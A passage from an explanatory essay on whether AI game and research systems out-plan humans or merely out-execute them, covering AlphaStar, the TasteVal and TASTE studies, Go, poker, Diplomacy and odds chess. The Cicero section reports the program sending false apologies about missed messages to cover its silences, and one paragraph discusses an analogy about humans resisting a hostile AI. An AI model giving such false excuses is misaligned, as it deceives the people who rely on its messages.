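Halving the limit made almost no difference. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the system's rating by 121 points, which on the paper's scale means losing to the normal version about 62% of the time. Surprisingly, the versions with a higher limit or none were also weaker than the normal one. The researchers suggest that those versions may have used their training to refine their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, a large advantage in execution could make a learning system a worse planner.

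Limiting how fast a program can act is a flawed test of its planning. The limit restricts the number of actions but not their accuracy. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could place a click to within about half the width of a medium-sized unit, and TLO noted that it might be able to tell that 32 units were facing 31. The limit also doesn't restrict how fast the program thinks between actions. And there is no agreed standard for a fair limit, as the paper acknowledges.

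A program trained under a speed limit also learns plans that suit the limit, so it differs from an unlimited program in both plan and speed. If researchers instead slow down a program that has already trained, its plans may fail only because it developed them for faster play. In the invented table, the AI would win 45% of games if it kept its existing plan but could execute it only as well as a human. An observer might conclude that the AI was a poor planner, even though it had found the best plan for its own abilities.

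In one internal test of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues trained a group of programs to follow 17 chosen human strategies, such as an early attack with cannons. These programs combined a human plan, at least in outline, with a machine's execution. AlphaStar's main versions, which were free to choose their own strategies, beat more and more of these programs as training went on. This is some evidence that AlphaStar's own plans were better for a machine player, but it is not conclusive, because the two groups trained differently and the main versions may also have become better at controlling their units.

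### Whether people gain by copying

Another test is whether people get better results when they adopt the AI's strategy. If they do, superhuman execution cannot explain the improvement, because the same people are carrying out the plan. AlphaStar's strategy of building extra workers would suit this test well. Poker players have in effect tried it by adopting the large "overbets" that programs favour.

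The copying test compares only the two results in the human column of the table, where the AI plan does 5 points worse. Someone who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that people could learn nothing about planning from the AI. The Stalker army would probably fail this test too.

People may also copy too little. A player who has learned only the first ten minutes of AlphaStar's play may not know how to continue when the opponent responds. Similarly, in the final test of Schut and colleagues' chess study, grandmasters noticed AlphaZero's move but chose another.

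Results can improve even when the new strategy is no better than the old one. A new opening may win for a few months, until opponents prepare for it. Players who study with computers may improve because they practise more or defend better. A fair trial would assign the new strategy to some players at random, give both groups the same practice, and continue until their opponents knew what to expect.

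### TasteVal: choosing experiments for the same coder

Planning is easier to separate from execution in research, because one person can choose an experiment and another can run it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this division to compare AI models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models.

In each attempt, a "Researcher" (a human or a model) described an experiment in words. A "Coder", always the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher then chose the next experiment. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours studying the field beforehand, and could not use AI to design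 experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

The main measure is how much computing time the Researcher needed. If the best expert reached a certain score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results differed greatly between problems. Three other models also averaged above 1 in their standard setup, but their intervals included 1, so they may not have been more efficient than the best expert. Among the leading models of their time, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

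Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's level much sooner than the expert did, but its final result was only slightly better. On a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1, it averaged 1.14. Scores on this scale have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The design isolates the choice of experiments because every researcher, human or model, had to run experiments through the same Coder. The Coder was not told whether it was working for a human or a model, and it was not supposed to fill important gaps in a plan or suggest what to try next. One automatic monitor rejected vague instructions before they reached the Coder, and another rejected reports that contained advice. A model that was merely better at programming would therefore have gained little.

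In the swap test's terms, TasteVal compares human and AI plans under AI execution. It includes no human programmers, so it cannot measure the interaction between planner and programmer. A Claude model might, for instance, describe experiments in a way that suits another Claude model, and the humans had more instructions rejected, about 5.6 per attempt against 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time, however, so they did not directly lower the humans' multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 run its own experiments without a separate Coder. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the Coder, which suggests that dividing the work did not hide much of its ability.

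The study does not show that the models thought better rather than just more. Only experiments counted towards the 40 hours, so a model could produce any amount of text while planning, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests that some of the advantage comes from the amount of thought. The models were also worse than the experts at ruling out chance results, an important part of the work. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

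The better solutions mostly combined or modified known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that an AI can choose among known kinds of plan more efficiently than experts, but it provides no example of a new kind of strategy.

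Real research also involves deciding which problem to work on, but the study supplied both the problems and a reliable score. In versions of four problems where the models could not see how their work would be scored, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not faced this harder version.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to the choice of problem. It compared models' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%. Unlike TasteVal, *TASTE* did not carry out the proposals, so a model that preferred a better project for reasons the researchers had missed would score lower. The result therefore shows that the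 model's judgement differs from the researchers', but only suggests that it is worse.

### Handing plans from one model to another

Other recent experiments separate planning from execution in AI agents, though they compare models with other models. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares different ways of writing a plan while keeping the executor the same. One language model sees the first page of a website and writes a plan for a task there. A second model receives the plan and chooses up to 30 actions, without randomness. But the second model still sees each new page and decides what to click, so it could rescue a bad plan or misread a good one. The form of plan that works best with this executor also might not work best with another.

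*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) finds that agents carrying out their own plans can fail in two ways. Some choose a good plan and then depart from it, and others follow a plan that does not suit the task. The researchers asked each model to choose one of four ways of planning, such as working through steps in order or searching among alternatives, and then passed the task to a program built to work that way. This greatly reduced the gap between what the agents declared and what they did. But the models still did not reliably choose the best way of planning for the task, and better execution could not fix that.

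## New strategies found by game-playing programs, and whether experts learned them

Programs have beaten the best human players at several games with strategies that experts had not considered or had rejected. They found these strategies in at least three ways: by searching without the conventions that human players inherit, by using options that experts had dismissed, and by taking risks that experts avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from people who built the programs or played against them. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they show that programs find such strategies, but not how often.

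### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played a "shoulder hit" elsewhere, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to limit that stone's influence on the centre. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled that Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line.

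Experts did not see the point of the move. According to Silver, some thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that the commentators could not begin to judge the move's merits. The move also puzzled people at DeepMind. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo and was watching from the London office, spent the next hour or two discussing with his colleagues what AlphaGo's plan might be.

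After the match, Google reported that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37, based on AlphaGo's own data. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had learned to predict human experts' moves before it began to play against itself. Its search and self-play training led it to choose the move even though its model of human play gave the move a very low probability.

Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in 2015, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played the move. But the estimate implies that about one in 10,000 strong players would have chosen it. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. People sometimes find moves that almost nobody would play, so a move's rarity is not enough to show superhuman planning.

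About 100 moves later, the stone from Move 37 was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls this incredible foresight, but AlphaGo may not have foreseen how the stone would help. A well-placed stone near the centre can help in many different fights, and AlphaGo chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, without working out one line of play to the end.

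AlphaGo Zero is a clearer example of a program finding strategies without relying on human convention, because it learned without any human games. Go players memorise standard corner sequences, called joseki, which earlier players refined over many centuries. Silver recalled that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played. It then dropped some in favour of sequences that humans did not know, which top players now study and use.

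A Go program that started from nothing arrived at the same corner patterns as human players, and such rediscoveries are as informative as the programs' inventions. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said after losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". The shared corner patterns make it unlikely that this is literally true.

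A program that rediscovers a known strategy can also come close to finding it first. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. A small learning program called M-FOS found a form of extortion in this game, which lets one player claim most of the gains from cooperation. Game theorists had described the same strategy at most ten years earlier.

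### Libratus and the overbet

Good poker players knew about overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, long before computers used them, but associated them with bad play. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet everything they have at any time. Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that when the pot holds $100, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

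The arithmetic of bluffing helps to explain why an overbet can work. Suppose the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent must call or fold. If the pot holds P and the bet is B, a call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against the unbeatable hand. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when the probability of a bluff is

b = B / (P + 2B)

For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, b is 100/300, or one third. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, it is 10,000/20,100, or almost one half. The larger bet therefore lets the bettor bluff more often without giving the opponent a profitable reply. But a player who bluffs too often will lose a great deal to opponents who call, while one who never bluffs will win only the small pot, because opponents will learn to fold. Weak players made overbets without the right share of bluffs, which is why strong players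 ignored the idea for so long.

Brown noticed that professionals sometimes spent five minutes on one of these decisions, even when they had the second-best hand possible. At the end of each day, his team gave them a record of every hand that Libratus had held. Poker players normally see only about a third of their opponents' hands, but the professionals lost even with this extra information. Afterwards, they said that overbetting was one of the main things they would do more often, and the tactic has become much more popular in high-stakes games. Brown credits Libratus, but professionals now also train with many other poker programs, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from that one match.

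### Diplodocus and Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, each player controls a European power in the years before the First World War. The players negotiate, then all reveal their orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. In a version called Gunboat Diplomacy, they may not talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from the moves. In 2022 Meta AI introduced Diplodocus, which plays Gunboat, and Cicero, which plays the full game. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues how the two programs played.

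Players usually rely on armies when playing Germany. Diplodocus instead built fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan would fail if France attacked from the west. France often had time to attack, but most French players did not, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, the only place it could build new units. It later recaptured some of this territory and finished in a very strong position.

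Zijlstra learned from these games. When under attack, he now heads for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia, instead of defending his home centres. This helped him match Diplodocus's results for a long time in one tournament. He still does not play its full German opening. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results with it, but he hates the thought of ruining a game he would otherwise have done well in.

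Suppose a cautious opening scores 30 points in every game, while a bold one scores 80 points in half of games and nothing in the others. The bold opening averages 40 points, so a program that learns to maximise its average score will choose it. Dharna and colleagues suggest that people avoid such openings because they judge risks with rules of thumb that give extra weight to the worst outcome. People may also have good reason to be cautious, for example if one bad result would eliminate them from a tournament. In that case the program chooses differently because it has a different goal, and it does not necessarily have more foresight.

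The German opening also relied on the French players' misjudgement, in the way that a chess engine that starts without a rook relies on its opponent's mistakes. If French players learned to attack immediately, the opening might stop working.

Two simple features of Cicero are enough to explain its most surprising tactic, which looks like clever deception but may have involved no planning. Its designers had set it up to send only messages that matched its real plans, because players who lie soon lose their allies' trust. A filter then removed any message that would put Cicero at a disadvantage. When Cicero was about to do something that an ally would dislike, every honest message about it failed the filter, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise and say that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks that it copied this excuse from human players,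 who often write something similar after a silence. Allies tended to forgive Cicero if it used the excuse on them only once.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Brown's and Zijlstra's accounts suggest that experts can learn from programs, but each describes only a few people. Go has much better records. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

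Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified each game's "novel move", the first to produce a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. After 2016, this move tended to come earlier in the game than the previous trend would suggest.

The researchers then compared the quality of novel moves and all other moves. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows average quality in percentage points, relative to moves that were not novel and were played before superhuman AI. The estimates allow for differences between players and between stages of the game.

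| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Before AI, playing a novel move usually weakened a player's position, and afterwards this disadvantage almost disappeared. But each game has only one novel move among the 60, so most of the overall improvement came from the other moves. Many of these followed the novel move, in positions that were already new to the players.

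Tests by Shin and colleagues make it unlikely that players improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had become unique by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from KataGo's recommended sequence, so they were not just reciting it. A player could still have copied a program's second choice or a general pattern.

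KataGo's evaluations are imperfect. Go programs have weaknesses, and a player who adopts their style may score well partly because KataGo does the scoring. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that it probably evaluates ordinary opening moves better than a professional does.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the improvement, because all the players experienced the same change. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe an earlier study that provides some evidence from a comparison group. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

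The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate soon returned to its earlier level. No major new family of openings appeared, whereas the early twentieth century had produced many. Beheim concludes that humans and programs had largely converged on the same openings, and that AlphaGo's play would have seemed much stranger to players in 1916 than it did in 2016.

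The two studies are compatible, because Shin and colleagues counted any new sequence as novel, even one within a familiar family of openings. Together they suggest that professionals learned many improvements from AI without having to abandon their whole understanding of the opening.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

The Go studies measured whether people played better, but not which ideas they had learned. Schut and colleagues tried to find particular ideas inside AlphaZero and teach them to four leading chess grandmasters.

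When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rejected. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in a rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give the preferred line a score of 0.9 and the rejected line 0.3. The researchers looked for weights that favoured the preferred line at every step, and kept as many of them as possible at zero so that each concept would be simple. (For concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid, they reversed the comparison.)

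The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training. The search produced a large number of candidates. Many were already known to humans or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

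The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter tests only whether a concept was missing from a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so some human player may still have thought of it.

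Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, both before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
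| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.) Overall, the success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one, because he thought his opponent could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than humans do to material and the king's safety, and more to space and active pieces. The grandmasters already knew all these considerations, so they had to learn when to change their priorities.

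The results are encouraging but limited. Only four grandmasters took part, and no others practised on unrelated puzzles for comparison. The final puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves. The researchers also did not retest the players months later or measure whether they won more games.

The researchers designed the first filter to keep only concepts that a program could learn from examples, so the experiment does not show what proportion of AlphaZero's ideas humans could learn. Many of the 97.6% that failed were probably useless outside a single position, so failing does not mean that a concept was too deep for people. But any concept that was both valuable and very hard to teach would have failed too.

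### A controlled test of learning from machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a much simpler task, which had the comparison group and some of the follow-up that the chess study lacked. People chose ten moves through a network of points, and each move gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. Participants worked in groups of eight over five "generations", and everyone after the first generation could watch and copy someone from the previous one.

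In the 15 all-human groups, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy. In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had found it during training. Human players in all of these groups learned it, and in nine groups it persisted through every later generation, after the machines had gone. Between about 30% and 50% of the people in these groups also described the strategy in their own words, so they were not only copying moves.

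A strategy can therefore be easy to learn even if it is very hard to find. The machines had an advantage partly because they practiced more, training on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people had for six. The conditions also made learning easy, since participants could see each player's score and nearly always chose to copy the best player. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are extremely useful, but people have not yet turned them into new intuitions.

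### Strategies that resist explanation

The 290-move endgame win is hard to explain partly because the database behind it records only each position's result and how long the win takes. A grandmaster who wanted to know why one move was better than another might learn only that the other took longer to win or let the opponent avoid losing.

People can learn from some database results, however. Timman learned from computer analysis of two bishops against a knight. Some endings have patterns that a person can remember and use, while others may have no explanation much shorter than the full list of moves. Any program that could calculate for long enough would have found the 290-move win, so it should not be credited to superior planning.

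Neural networks raise a different difficulty, because their reasons may exist in a form that people cannot read. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level network, which processes a position in a series of layers. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Accuracy also fell by 10 to 20% on positions from games with randomised starting arrangements, which suggests that the network had relied partly on memorised patterns.

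Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien ways of representing chess. Or perhaps the deeper layers have already used the human concepts and are now choosing a move, so the concepts no longer need to be readable. Other work also suggests that the drift is less general. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues could still identify human strategic themes in AlphaZero's late layers with at least 90% accuracy, and those layers also contained the concepts they taught to grandmasters. So people may be able to learn unfamiliar concepts from deep in a network.

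### Which kinds of "unforeseen" these cases support

| Strategy | Unnamed before its use? | Unrecognised when experts saw it? | Still unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes, on the fifth line | Yes, at first | No |
| Libratus's overbets | No | Yes, experts had thought them bad | No |
| Diplodocus's German fleets | Unclear, but experts avoided them | Yes, by most opponents | No |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Probably, in their specific form | Often | Partly |
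| 290-move endgame win | Yes | Yes, for most of its moves | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for the claim that programs find good strategies that experts have not named or have wrongly rejected. There is much weaker evidence that people cannot understand such strategies afterwards. The best example of a strategy people cannot understand comes from exhaustive calculation, and experts who studied the other strategies could usually explain them or use at least some of them.

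But experts needed time to learn the new strategies, and games made learning unusually easy. Experts had records of every move, a clear result, and often a program they could consult as many times as they liked. Lee Sedol could study Move 37 after the match, but that did not help him during the second game. Later study would also not help anyone who had to stop an unfamiliar plan the first time it was used.

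## How a model of the opponent's mistakes can overcome a material handicap

Chess players of very different strength can even up the contest by playing an odds game, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Odds games show roughly how much material extra skill can offset. If a program starts without a rook and wins half its games against an opponent, its extra skill is worth about a rook against that opponent.

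### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal tried to measure this rate in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. With titotal rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, titotal could expect to score about one point in 1.3 million normal games.

titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, then played about 30 more before winning, a success rate of roughly 2%.

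titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. Players traditionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. With all its pieces except the king counted, a full army is worth 39 points, and Stockfish without its queen had 30. If the players traded off all the bishops and knights, the totals would be 27 and 18, so titotal's advantage would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The extra rook was harder to use because rooks do little in the opening. By the time titotal's came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

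titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said that the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, they might have an advantage of that size. titotal accepted that chess could not show how large the advantage would need to be.

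While describing the rook games, titotal also remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in them, because a grandmaster could choose traps that a particular opponent would find difficult. The main weakness of the experiment is that Stockfish does not choose its moves this way.

### Why ordinary engines play odds games badly

An ordinary engine chooses its moves assuming the opponent will reply almost perfectly. In a made-up example, an engine is a rook down and can either trade pieces or keep them on the board. If it trades, it has a 5% chance of winning whatever the human does. If it keeps the pieces, the human has one correct reply, which cuts the engine's chance to 2%, and one tempting mistake, which raises it to 80%.

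An engine that expects the correct reply will trade, because 5% is better than 2%. But if this human makes the mistake 40% of the time, keeping the pieces gives the engine a winning chance of

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 2% = 33.2%

Assuming a perfect opponent does less harm in a level position, where a move that is good against perfect play is usually good against a human too. In a lost position, every move fails against perfect play, so the engine's ranking of those moves is a poor guide to which ones would give a human trouble. titotal's results therefore show what a queen is worth against a program that did not choose its moves to induce human mistakes, and they understate what a skilled player could do without a queen.

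Lack of practice is another problem. The program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) learned chess by AlphaZero's methods, from games that began with all the pieces. Its developers found that in odds games it played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly when missing only a bishop (Lc0, 2023). Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that the network evaluated positions as if the missing bishop were still there, and so neglected the weak pawns it would have defended.

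### Training against imitations of human players

The developers' first remedy was a setting called contempt, which specifies how much stronger Leela is than its opponent. Leela uses it to adjust its estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss. With contempt, Leela traded pieces less readily, but the setting contains no information about which mistakes a human is likely to make.

In 2024 the developers began training separate networks for odds games. They started from a strong existing network and had Leela play a piece down against programs that imitate human players, including Maia, which learned to predict human moves. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* proposed it as a teaching aid, since players who keep making a predictable kind of mistake know what to practise. An opponent can also use that predictability to beat them.

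Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, said in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 training games. Kolby McGowan, another developer, explained in the same discussion that the two sides never switch colours during training. The network therefore learns to play odds chess with one colour and to expect human play from the other, and its search can look for moves that humans tend to answer badly.

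The new networks were much stronger. At knight odds, one of them beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in an unofficial online match. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with the best earlier result, by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Better predictions of human mistakes explain only part of the improvement, because the new networks had also practised with pieces missing. A later change to the search gives clearer evidence about the effect of the predictions.

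### How search-contempt works

Even with the new networks, searching more positions improved Leela's odds play only up to a point, and then made it worse. The developers had to limit its search to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains the problem and offers a solution.

Leela's ordinary search is the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero uses. It builds its tree of continuations one position at a time. On each pass, or visit, it starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. At every step it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

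Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the visits that followed move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives the move before the search, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number that followed the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P(a) but few visits. As visits accumulate, this term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results. The search chooses moves this way for both players, so the opponent's replies in the tree keep improving.

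Search-contempt changes only the opponent's part of the tree:

1. In positions where it is Leela's turn, the search works as before, however many visits it makes.
2. In positions where it is the opponent's turn, the search also works as before, until it has made a fixed number of visits, L.
3. At that point the program freezes the counts. If the search has followed a reply *a* on n(a) of the L visits, every later visit picks that reply at random with probability n(a)/L, even if the search has since discovered that it is a blunder.
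4. When the search ends, Leela plays the move that it visited most.

In the earlier example, let L be 40, and suppose that after 40 visits to the position where Leela has kept its pieces, the search has followed the correct reply 24 times and the mistake 16 times. Search-contempt fixes these proportions at 60% and 40%. It can make thousands more visits, which improve Leela's own later moves, and still value the position at 33.2%. An ordinary search would learn that the mistake is a mistake and almost stop considering it. After 4,000 visits it might have followed the correct reply 3,900 times and the mistake 100 times, for an average of

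(3,900 × 2% + 100 × 80%) / 4,000 = 3.95%

This is below the 5% for trading pieces, so Leela would trade. It would abandon a good trap because its further search had also found the way out.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
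| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

In the ordinary version, extra search improves Leela's own moves, which probably explains why its results improve between 100 and 800 positions. But it also improves the replies Leela expects, until the expected opponent is far stronger than the real one and Leela plays much like an engine built for normal chess. By 20,000 positions, this harm outweighs the benefit of better moves. Search-contempt keeps that benefit and limits how much the expected replies improve, so its results improve throughout.

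More computation therefore made the planner worse when its model of the opponent was wrong, and much better when the model was roughly right. According to Joshi, search-contempt also added about 150 Elo points to the programs' strength against humans online, enough to raise an expected score from 50% to about 70%.

This method can lead Leela to set a trap that the opponent sees through. Joshi gives an example from a game of normal chess that Leela played against itself with L set to only 5. The best move would have kept the position balanced. Leela instead pushed a pawn to d6, because a search of five visits rated the resulting position slightly favourable. That position was in fact lost, with a value of −0.82 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). McGowan reported in December 2025 that the programs now spend part of their search on ordinary analysis, to prevent most blunders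 of this kind. He also said that a long search still eventually refutes Leela's tricks, and Leela then stops trying them.

### Winning with objectively bad moves

Rock-paper-scissors shows in a simpler form why a good move against one opponent may be a bad move in general. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

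Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses this comparison to explain Leela's style. In one example, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, although the retreat worsens its position and an opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish it. Leela also chooses strange pawn structures that human players have little experience with. A standard engine would mark some of these moves as errors because it measures them against perfect replies, so anyone who used one to judge Leela's play would underestimate its skill.

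Some odd-looking moves do not depend on human psychology. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), a forum member suggested that Leela plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and that this would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman partly disagreed. He argued that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, since it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He said that the odds programs were far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games, and probably better by a smaller margin against traditional engines.

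Human players have always tried to complicate games they are losing, and titotal's rule about trading pieces is the standard response. Leela's opponents can know this general plan before the game starts and still lose, because Leela keeps finding the particular complications that people handle badly.

### Results against strong players

The strictest test at a slow speed was on 29 November 2025, when players at a chess club in Jerusalem faced Leela for prize money. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed on a single graphics card. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, roughly a thousand points above titotal's, and Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* calculates a performance rating of 2321 for Leela. Leela's true strength may be higher, because 12 of the 17 players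 at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

The humans who won simplified into winning endgames, and they had to play very accurately. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela won mostly through deep complications that masters can usually work out if they have enough time, not through obvious blunders.

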